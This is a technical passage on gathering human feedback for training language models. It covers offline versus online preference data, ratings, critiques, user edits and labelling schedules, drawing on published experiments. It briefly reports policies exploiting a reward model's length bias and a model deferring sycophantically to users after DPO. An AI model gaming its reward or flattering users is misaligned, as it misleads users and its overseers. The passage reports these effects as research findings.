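In the first test, training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run exactly, because the policy went through the same updates. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the online run's advantage. With this loss function, then, a dataset can cover all the right outputs and still be less effective, because the policy trains on many of them at the wrong stage. Coverage explained more of the result when the policy only imitated the better answers, since the shuffled pairs then worked about as well as the online run. The gap also narrowed as policies grew larger.

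The second test trained a policy offline on comparisons between answers written by the finished online policy. Those answers were much better than the supervised starting model's, yet the new policy ended up far worse than the one that wrote them. Tang and colleagues also varied where each answer in a pair came from. Offline training worked best when at least one answer came from the starting model. A larger difference in quality between the two answers did not help by itself. If a developer can afford only one round of labels, these results favour spending it on the starting model's own outputs.

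### Ten thousand fresh pairs against a hundred thousand old ones

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported what looks like a tenfold saving. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 500 chat prompts.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.8% |
| DPO on 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7% |
| DPO on 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9% |
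| DPO on 10,000 offline pairs, then on 10,000 online pairs | 14.6% |

PairRM, a model that ranks answers, labelled all the online pairs, while people labelled about two thirds of the offline collection and GPT-4 models the rest. The online run also saved fewer labels than it appears to, because it began from a model already trained on 10,000 offline pairs, so the comparison is between 20,000 pairs and 100,000. Each online pair was the best and worst of five answers, so a person choosing the pairs would have had to read all five.

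The online prompts also all came from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, while most of the offline pairs came from other sources, including Reddit summaries. The online pairs may therefore have been better suited to a chat test. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 15% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even the rise from 12.7% to 14.6% could be largely chance.

The average score on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 55.3 with the online pairs but rose to 56.0 with 100,000 offline pairs. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is unlikely to learn new knowledge from its own answers. The experiment is a reason to try training chat models on fresh outputs judged by a machine, but it doesn't justify cutting a budget for human labels by 90%.

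### Fixed pairs from the starting model

If a fixed dataset is useful because it is close to the starting model, then sampling every answer from that model should recover much of the online advantage. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested this with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Their offline runs used only answers from the starting model, while their online runs sampled answers from the current policy at every step. A reward model judged the chat answers, and a program checked the final answers to mathematics problems.

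| Test | Starting model | Offline | Online | Share of the online gain reached offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 46% |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 46% |
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 56% |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 44% |

Offline training on the starting model's outputs therefore achieved about half of what online training did. Most of the rest didn't require updating the sampling policy at every step. Updating it every 10 steps gave 81.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and updating it every 100 steps matched the fully online result on Math500.

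The mathematics scores help to show whether the offline runs fell short because the reward model became unreliable or because they lacked fresh outputs. A reward model for chat can become less accurate as the policy changes, and in these runs the answers got longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't have this problem, yet the offline runs fell short by a similar share in mathematics. So fresh outputs can help even when the scoring remains reliable, and in that case buying new human labels would be a mistake.

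### When a fixed dataset does better

Fresh outputs can also be worse. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on answers from UltraFeedback, which other models had written, or on the model's own answers. PairRM judged both sets. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round:

| Model | Before | Fixed dataset | Own answers |
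|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised version | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, gained three times as much from its own answers as from the fixed dataset. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from the fixed dataset. Phi-2 got slightly worse with its own answers, though all its changes were under two points.

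The order reversed in Zephyr's second round: after one round on the fixed dataset, a second round on its own answers took it to 33.3%, while another on the fixed dataset took it only to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that preference training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer and then gains more from high-quality answers, which by then it can write itself.

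Answer length supports the first half of this account. Zephyr's answers were initially short and more than doubled in average length after training on the fixed dataset, so the dataset probably contained a kind of answer that Zephyr rarely wrote. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that online preference training depends on what the model already generates and cannot by itself find good behaviour that the model almost never shows.

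Zephyr's gains from UltraFeedback, a fixed dataset, seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that their starting model improved very little when trained on answers from a better policy, but the datasets were different. UltraFeedback contains answers from many models, while Tang and colleagues took both answers in each pair from one heavily trained policy. Their starting model had also already trained on every answer in the original dataset, which served the same purpose as UltraFeedback did for Zephyr.

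### What developers of open models do

Some recent open models are trained on a fixed dataset first and fresh outputs later. Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, all from the Allen Institute for AI, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on fixed pairs, then reinforcement learning on fresh outputs, mostly with answers that a program can check. This order isn't universal, as *Represented but misread* (2026) lists reinforcement learning before DPO for Apertus 1.5, another open model.

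The fixed pairs involve little or no new human labelling. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts, each with one answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. The developers simply treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. Scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo changed as follows:

| Test | Supervised | After DPO on fixed pairs | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
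|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Training on the fixed pairs improved mathematics, programming and chat but slightly weakened the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised that ability above its original level but erased the whole gain in chat. The stages used different signals and ran in sequence, so the table can't show which approach is better. However, the developers found that reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the fixed pairs were useful preparation.

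Neither answer in these pairs came from Olmo, and the pairs depended on a large difference in quality, which Tang and colleagues had found unhelpful by itself. This may be because Olmo's supervised stage had already trained the model on similar long reasoning traces. Tülu 3's developers followed Tang and colleagues' advice more closely. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes preference pairs that compare the supervised model's own answers with those of other models. The developers call these pairs "on-policy", but they count as a fixed dataset here because they were ready before DPO began.

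A fixed dataset can also be reused for another model, with some care. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's preference pairs for DPO on a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. The first attempt made the model less accurate. Switching off the mechanism that balances work between the parts fixed this, so the data were not the cause.

Other side effects do come from the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrongly deferred to users more than twice as often after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not bring the rate back down. Preference pairs judged by a GPT model caused less of this than pairs that relied on the difference between a large and a small model. A developer who checks only benchmark scores could miss such a change.

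### A test for a fixed dataset

These results suggest some signs to look for before training.

| Question | A fixed dataset will probably do | A fixed dataset will probably fall short |
|---|---|---|
| How much should the model's behaviour change? | A little, as with a change of tone or format | A lot, so that typical outputs will be unlike the labelled ones |
| Who wrote the labelled outputs? | The starting model wrote at least one in each pair | A much better or much older model wrote both |
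| What are people judging? | Something a pretrained model easily recognises, such as cheerfulness | Something a policy can fake, such as accuracy |
| How good are the starting model's own answers? | Rarely good, so varied answers from other models can teach it more at first | Often good, so the model can learn more from its own |

The signs can conflict. In the sentiment task, the policy moved a long way, but the fixed dataset was still enough because the quality was easy to recognise. A small trial is more reliable than these signs. The developer trains on the fixed dataset, then has people compare about 400 pairs of answers to new prompts, each with one answer from the starting model and one from the trained policy. Averaging the reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities over the same pairs gives its predicted win rate.

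Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer the trained policy 75% of the time, but they prefer it only 60% of the time. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the reward model predicted held-out labels from the original dataset well, it has probably become unreliable on the policy's new outputs, and labels on those outputs are worth buying. The 400 trial labels can go into the next round of training.

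If people's choices match the prediction, the reward model is still reliable, and online sampling with it is the cheaper next step. A developer who used DPO without a reward model can have people compare answers from an early checkpoint with answers from the final one. If they prefer the early checkpoint's answers, training has gone further than the dataset supports. The policy can't replace people in this check because, in Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies did no better than chance at judging pairs of their own answers.

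## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and corrections

In most of the experiments so far, people chose between outputs. They could also have rated each output, explained what was wrong with it, corrected it or written a better one. These forms of feedback differ in how much information they give the learner and how long they take. The most informative form often takes so long that people's time is better spent giving a simpler one.

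### How much information a label carries

Take the earlier question about the South African president, which one model answered with "Jacob Zuma".

| Form | What the person might give | Information ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | The Ramaphosa answer is better | 1 bit |
| Best of four | The third answer is best | 2 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | The Zuma answer gets a 2 | 2.8 bits |
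| Critique | "This president left office years ago" | Grows with length |
| Edit | The same answer with the name replaced | Grows with length |
| Demonstration | A complete new answer | Grows with length |

A choice among k options carries at most log₂(k) bits, and reaches that limit only if every option was equally likely to win beforehand and the labeller makes no mistakes. If the better of two outputs wins 84% of comparisons, as the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers suggested, one comparison carries only 0.37 bits about which output is better. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, also hired a second group of labellers without a screening test. Its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, which implies that the better output wins about 87% of comparisons and that each comparison carries 0.44 bits.

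Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the other three, they picked the best output 76% of the time, and each choice gave 0.83 bits of information about which output was best. The labellers they hired probably gave less information per choice, because they matched the researchers' choices only 38% of the time on the sentiment task.

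By the same measure, a demonstration could carry thousands of bits, but most of them describe incidental wording. Bit counts are useful for comparing one kind of choice with another, but they are a poor guide to whether a choice or a written answer teaches a model more about what people want.

### Information per minute

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained models to summarise novels, reports how long labellers spent on short passages. They took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 1.5 to compare two summaries of it and 4 to write one. Reading therefore took up more than half the time needed for a single comparison, and a labeller who judges several summaries of the same passage only has to read it once.

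Suppose picking the best of four summaries takes as long as three comparisons, because the labeller compares two and then compares the winner with each of the others.

| Task | Minutes | Ceiling in bits | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Two pairs on different passages | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Best of four on one passage | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 | 2 | 17 |
| All three pairs among three summaries | 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 | 2.58 | 22 |

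Choosing the best of four summaries gives three comparisons, which would have taken 12 minutes as separate pairs. But the three comparisons share a winner, so together they provide at most 2 bits of information, not 3. Measured in bits, best of four provides more information per minute than separate pairs only when reading the prompt takes longer than comparing two outputs. Separate pairs are therefore better for a one-line question with long answers, and they also cover more prompts.

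Wu and colleagues used the last arrangement in the table. Three summaries can be ranked in six possible orders, so a ranking gives at most log₂(6) = 2.58 bits. In practice, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including its share of the reading, which was less than the 2.3 minutes they had estimated.

They also tested whether comparisons or demonstrations taught the model more. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and then 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, 10,000 of each was clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations. At the measured speeds, 10,000 demonstrations take about 1,080 hours to collect and 10,000 comparisons about 300. Demonstrations were a good use of labeling time at first, but once the model could write a decent summary, it learned more from comparisons of its own summaries.

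Comparisons also don't require the labeller to be good at the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people trained a game-playing agent by judging its actions, and the agent eventually played better than they did.

Asking labellers to explain their judgements can add a little time or a lot. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found that people needed about 57 seconds to judge a chatbot conversation and then nearly five minutes to talk through their reasons. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to mark the passages they liked and disliked in two long answers and tick boxes for the reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, because labellers had to read a source document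 and both answers closely in either case.

### Where ratings go wrong

A rating can convey more information than a choice between two outputs, but it also depends on how strict the rater is. If a strict rater gives a good output a 5 and a lenient rater gives a poor one the same score, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings learns that they are equally good. A comparison avoids this because one person judges both outputs, so their strictness cancels out.

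Ratings also need more judgements than comparisons to cover the same outputs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of answers, with four people judging each item. This took 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings, and the 6,000 judgements cost $1,000, or about 17 cents each. Comparisons can save little time, however. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that they were barely faster than ratings for image captions, though more consistent between people.

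Raters' standards can also shift during training. Zhang and colleagues note that people's feedback often depends on how well the agent currently performs, and that they praise the same behaviour less as the agent improves. This is a particular problem for online feedback, where a 5 in the first week may mean a different level of quality from a 5 in the sixth. Developers who collect ratings in rounds can include some old outputs in each new batch to measure how much the standards have shifted.

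Ratings are still useful when the developer needs to know whether an output is acceptable, since the winner of a comparison may be the better of two bad answers. Developers can also train a reward model on ratings. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained to predict ratings on a seven-point scale was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons.

### Corrections on the learner's own mistakes

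More demonstrations may not teach a learner to recover from mistakes if the demonstrators don't make those mistakes themselves. For example, a skilled driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows a learner how to get back from the edge, so the learner has no example to follow when it eventually drifts there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The corrections are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all the data, and the cycle repeats.

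Let T be the number of steps in the task, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The guarantees are

extra cost after copying demonstrations ≤ T² · ε

extra cost when the learner is accurate in its own situations ≤ u · T · ε

Here, ε is the chance of a wrong action in situations reached by the expert (first line) or the learner (second line). The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

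The T² term appears because a copying learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can spoil every step after it. On average, about half the task remains after the mistake, which gives roughly T²ε/2. If the learner knows how to recover, a mistake adds only u to the total loss, however much of the task is left.

Ross and colleagues also give a formula for a constructed problem in which mistakes really do compound. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and u = 2, the figures are:

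| Steps in the task | Limit for copied demonstrations | Expected mistakes in the constructed problem | Limit with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 40 | 17.7 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 160 | 62.5 | 0.8 |

The last column makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is. The learner's own situations are more varied than the expert's, so its error rate there may be higher, and DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with T. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and a number of rounds that grows with u and T. Most importantly, DAgger's advantage depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

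For a language model, each token is a step. A wrong line early in a calculation can spoil everything after it, while a clumsy adjective usually does little harm, so corrections should matter more for the calculation. Editing a finished answer differs slightly from DAgger, because the first change shows what the editor would have written at a point the model reached, but the text after it continues from the editor's wording.

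### Written critiques

An annotator who writes a critique describes what is wrong with an output and leaves the model to work out the correction. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), people described the most important fault in each model-written summary of a Reddit post. A language model then wrote five revisions of each summary and chose the one that seemed to follow the critique best. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

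The same labellers also compared two summaries of each post and wrote one of their own. A comparison took 62 seconds on average, while writing a critique took 183 and writing a summary 196. The hours in this table are these times multiplied by 5,000 posts, and the win rates are how often people preferred a model's summary to a human-written one.

| Method | Human hours | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original summariser | No new labels | 22.5% |
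| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original summariser's outputs | No new labels | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on people's summaries | 272 | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions from critiques | 253 | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 outputs | 339 | 50.8% |

Critiques did slightly better than demonstrations and took slightly less time, but they beat training with no new labels by only 4 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could account for much of that lead. The reward model produced a larger gain, and its 5,000 comparisons took only about 85 hours. Even without any critiques, using it to choose among 64 outputs of the original summariser beat every fine-tuned model that wrote just one. The drawback is the computation needed to generate 64 summaries for every one the user sees.

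Critiques achieved so little partly because the model often failed to follow them. The chosen revision addressed the critique's main point 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a revision picked at random and 31% for revisions written without seeing the critique. People who wrote a summary from scratch covered the point 74% of the time. Much of the improvement also came from asking for another draft. People preferred uncritiqued revisions to the original 59% of the time, compared with 64% for critiqued revisions and 69% after selection.

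A developer who buys critiques should therefore check a sample of the revisions before training on them. Critiques can be faster to write than these were. *MINT* (2023) measured 96 seconds for a turn of written feedback to a model solving a problem, or about $90 for 100 turns at the average US wage.

CH-Wang and colleagues got more from critiques by tying them to particular passages. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the passages people disliked, one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo score (a rating computed from wins and losses) of 1634, while a model trained on plain choices scored 1465. The 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, although its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points.

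Each marked-up pair of answers yields about ten training pairs, but the extra pairs account for little of the gain. When limited to 277 pairs, the number that the plain choices supplied, the rewrites still scored 1620. The rewrites seem to have helped because the two texts in each pair differed mainly in the fault that someone had pointed out.

Such similar pairs can be hard to train on. DPO sometimes made the model degenerate badly, so the researchers used a related loss designed for small contrasts. The labellers also rarely marked the same passages, so quality can't be checked by having two people mark the same answer and counting the overlap. The low overlap doesn't mean they disagreed, because nobody had asked them to find every fault.

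### Edits by people who need the text

When someone uses a model to draft an email and corrects the draft before sending it, the developer gets the correction without paying for it. The correction is also made to the current model's own output, as in DAgger. However, users edit for their own purposes and stop when the text is good enough for them.

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used edits without fine-tuning the model. After each substantial edit, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the preference behind it, such as a liking for bullet points. For a new document, the system looked up descriptions from similar documents and added a summary of them to the prompt. Over 200 rounds with a simulated user, this reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

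The simulated user preferred different styles for different kinds of document, and the system had to infer which style applied. When it inferred a single general preference from the early edits, summaries needed about a third more editing. In a small test with three people, the system's 20 summaries needed 211 tokens of editing in total, against 98 for a version given the true preferences.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines how to fine-tune language models on users' edits. One edit can serve as three kinds of feedback. The edited text is a demonstration, the original and edited texts form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a score.

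A model trained to imitate edited texts also learns whatever faults the user left in. Misra and colleagues quantified this using γ, the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the best possible answer. In the worst case, perfect imitation of the edits leaves a share 1 − γ of the original distance from the best policy. If γ is 0.3, that share is 70%, and more edits of the same old drafts can't reduce it. Training on edits of each new model's drafts can reduce it to 49% after two rounds in total and 17% after five. A preference pair is safer when edits are partial, since it requires only that the edited text be better than the original.

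They tested this with a simulated user, who fixed either all or only some of the faults in the training drafts. At test time, the user always fixed every fault. The figures show how much editing the trained model's drafts still needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
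| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edited and original text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation almost halved the editing that summaries needed when the training edits were complete, but barely helped when they were partial. DPO did better with partial edits, but with complete ones its summaries needed more editing than the untrained model's, perhaps because models trained with it tended to produce repetitive text. Combining the losses worked much better for summaries but did not beat DPO on emails. Misra and colleagues therefore also tried training several policies and using new users' edits to choose among them. This never gave the best result in any column of results, but it avoided the worst failures.

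### Replies that give a score and a hint

Many users reply to an answer instead of editing or rating it. A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" contains more information than a click on an accept or reject button. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains on these replies while people use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on their own computers.

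A judge model reads each reply and votes several times on whether the previous answer was good, bad or neutral. The majority vote becomes the reward. Some replies also contain a usable correction, which the judge condenses into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates the probability of each word in the answer and of its most likely alternatives. Training then moves the model towards the words that the hint made more probable.

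Wang and colleagues simulated a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, an assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions it took for the model's first answer to meet the user's wishes three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
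| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes about the user and does no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The two signals together worked better than either alone. But training a separate model for each user was no faster than keeping notes, as Gao and colleagues' system does. Training was faster only when the users shared a model, perhaps because each user then benefited from what the model had learned from the others.

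It isn't settled whether scores or hints work better. The Decoder reported in *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* that, in the first version of the experiment, scores alone and hints alone performed equally well in the student's case after eight training steps. Hints can also do harm. In a test with a larger model, picking at random among the candidate hints raised the average number of sessions from 15.8 to 16.1, while well-chosen hints reduced it to about 12.5.

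The simulated wishes were also unusually easy to detect. For example, the assistant objected to any grading shorter than 100 tokens. Real users may change the subject, accept a wrong answer or complain about something the model didn't cause. The judge would have to tell these replies apart before using any of them as a label.

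## Deciding how often to collect labels and update the model

A developer who collects feedback during training repeats the same steps, whatever form the feedback takes. The policy produces outputs, and people label some of them. The developer then updates the reward model, updates the policy, and checks whether to run another round. Each round can take anything from two hours to several months. Shorter rounds keep the labeled outputs closer to what the current policy produces, but they leave less time to catch mistakes.

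### Sampling outputs

The developer first has to choose which version of the policy to show people. The latest version produces the outputs that most need labels, but training tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, which limits what people can teach it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) partly dealt with this problem by showing labellers answers from several versions of an early Anthropic chatbot at once. Some comparisons set an older version against a newer one, which also let them measure progress. But they had to keep several large models running and use some labels on outputs that the newest policy would no longer produce.

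### Obtaining labels

Next comes the question of how many labels to wait for before training continues. Ziegler and colleagues settled this with a formula. Before the policy produced its nth training output, they required

l(n) = N0 + (N − N0) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

labels, where N0 is the number collected before training, N is the total and T is the number of outputs in the whole run. With 10,000 initial labels out of 60,000, the schedule is:

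| Share of training completed | Labels required |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 25% | 31,875 |
| 50% | 47,500 |
| 75% | 56,875 |
| 100% | 60,000 |

The first quarter of training therefore needs 21,875 new labels and the last quarter only 3,125. Ziegler and colleagues don't explain why they front-loaded the labels, but one possible reason is that a label collected at the very end improves the reward model too late to affect the policy. The labeling rate is proportional to 1 − n/T, the share of training still to come, so the average label collected during training has two thirds of the run left to influence, compared with half if the labels arrived at a constant rate.

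At the extreme, where N0 equals N, front-loading becomes offline feedback, and no label describes the outputs of a partly trained policy.

The main drawback of this step is waiting. If labellers deliver 5,000 labels a day, the 50,000 labels due after the start take at least ten days, even if the training itself needs only one. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests open so that labellers never ran out of work. A queue like this delays the labels, so even fully online feedback applies to a slightly earlier version of the policy. At the start of the example, the schedule has one label per 20 outputs, so the policy produces about 20,000 more outputs while labellers work through 1,000 requests. That is 39 training batches at the size used for summaries, rising to 78 by the halfway point.

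### Updating the reward model and the policy

A developer can retrain the reward model on the newest labels, all the labels so far, or a sample from every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared these options over four rounds, each with simulated labels for 1,000 prompts. Pooling all the labels gave a higher true reward than using only the latest round or a mixed sample no larger than one round. All three options require buying the same number of labels, so pooling only adds computing time. If each round adds one batch and training starts afresh each time, pooling over four rounds means training on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches in total, compared with 4 when using only the newest labels.

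The researchers also tried keeping the old reward models and averaging their scores, which did little better than using only the newest one. With a larger reward model, averaging did almost as well as pooling the labels.

The policy, too, can either continue from the previous round or restart from the starting model. Restarting was the safest choice in the same experiments. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, partly because its outputs had lost their variety. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies allowed steady improvement, but worked less well than a full restart. Restarting discards the computation used to train earlier policies and limits how far the policy can move in total. These policies had only 410 million parameters, so the effect may not be the same size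 in larger ones.

### Checking the result

Ziegler and colleagues tracked the policy's progress while collecting labels. At a constant rate, they asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs, two from the starting model and two from the current policy, and measured how often the current policy won. They could also add these labels to the reward model's training data, so the comparisons added little to the cost of labelling.

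Someone also has to monitor the model during training. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still wrote fluent text. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as very bad, so the policy learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

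At the end of each round, the developer can also repeat the 400-pair trial that tests whether a fixed dataset is enough, and buy new labels only if people's choices no longer match the reward model's predictions.

### Rounds of a week or more

Ziegler and colleagues tried fully online collection and then recommended collecting labels in batches. In their online system, a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could stop all three. By the time quality control identified a poor labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's labels. With batches, the developer can check the labels before training on them and work on one part of the system at a time.

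Bai and colleagues at Anthropic similarly updated their models about once a week. Over about five weeks, they collected 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness, or about 4,400 a week. For each update, they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy.

To test whether the newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of answers from the model before RLHF. The other used an equal mixture of those comparisons, comparisons of answers a reward model had picked from several candidates (usually 16), and comparisons of answers from the weekly policies. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that varied, higher-quality outputs make labels more useful, but only a third of the mixture came from the weekly updates, so the test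 doesn't isolate their effect. The team also changed its pool of labellers during the project and thinks label quality probably improved.

Later labels were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with labellers on 74% of comparisons from the original model, 70% of those with picked answers and 67% of those from the weekly policies. As answers improve, they differ less, so each label will probably give a weaker signal in later rounds.

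Meta followed a similar pattern for Llama 2, but collected labels more often than it updated the policy. It gathered feedback in 14 stages and ran five rounds of preference training, according to Interconnects' *frontier model post training*. The newsletter counts six rounds for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron. It attributes the rounds mostly to practical reasons, since labelling companies deliver in batches and small training runs reveal problems early. Meta also pooled its data, starting with 1.5 million public comparisons and keeping them in the training mixture throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

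Purchased preference data still tends to arrive weekly. According to Lambert, buyers use the first weeks to settle the instructions and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team whose training system isn't ready by then may have to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from a model it has little confidence in. It can't easily postpone the work, because it had to book the labellers well in advance.

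### How old the training outputs can be

A training loop can be out of date in two ways. The reward model may have learned from labels on an older policy's outputs, and the policy may be training on outputs from an older version of itself. Most experiments on staleness vary only the age of the policy's training outputs and use an automated judge. They help decide how often to generate new outputs from the policy, but they don't show how often to collect new human labels.

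Training on slightly old outputs saves time. If a system must finish generating a batch before training on it, one very long answer can leave most of the processors idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by using some processors to generate new outputs while others train on earlier ones.

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much quality drops when a policy trains on summaries written by an earlier version of itself. The policy wrote N batches of summaries at a time and then trained on them one by one, so the last batch was N − 1 updates old when it was used. Each run had 256 updates, so with N = 64 the policy wrote new summaries only four times.

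Results for N = 1 and N = 2 were almost the same, and the win rate declined as N rose towards 64. With PPO, older outputs slowed the policy's progress along the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't worsen the trade-off itself. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a similar result from ScaleRL, a larger study, in which staleness affected how efficiently training used compute but not the best performance it could reach.

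How stale the outputs can get before training suffers depends on the training method. PPO did best with fresh outputs but got worse quickly as they aged. DPO on newly sampled pairs held up much better and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Using two outputs per prompt doesn't fully explain DPO's advantage, because training the policy to imitate the better of two outputs didn't hold up. Older outputs also harmed larger policies less, but using a larger reward model made no difference. Using this approach with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained about 40% faster and matched the quality of ordinary training, as judged by GPT-4.

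Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline training, online training and settings in between, which they call "semi-online". In these, the model that generates outputs receives the latest weights only after a set number of updates.

| Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 83.1 | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | not tested |
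| 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 | 39.4 |
| 100 | unstable | unstable | 39.3 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 38.2 | 36.4 |

The chat results are less consistent than the math results. Refreshing every 10 updates looks clearly worse on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but with an older GPT-4 model as the judge it comes within two points of online training.

The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered them all. With 100 updates between refreshes, the policy would have trained on each prompt about three times before getting new answers. That may be why this setting was unstable for chat but worked for mathematics, which had far more prompts.

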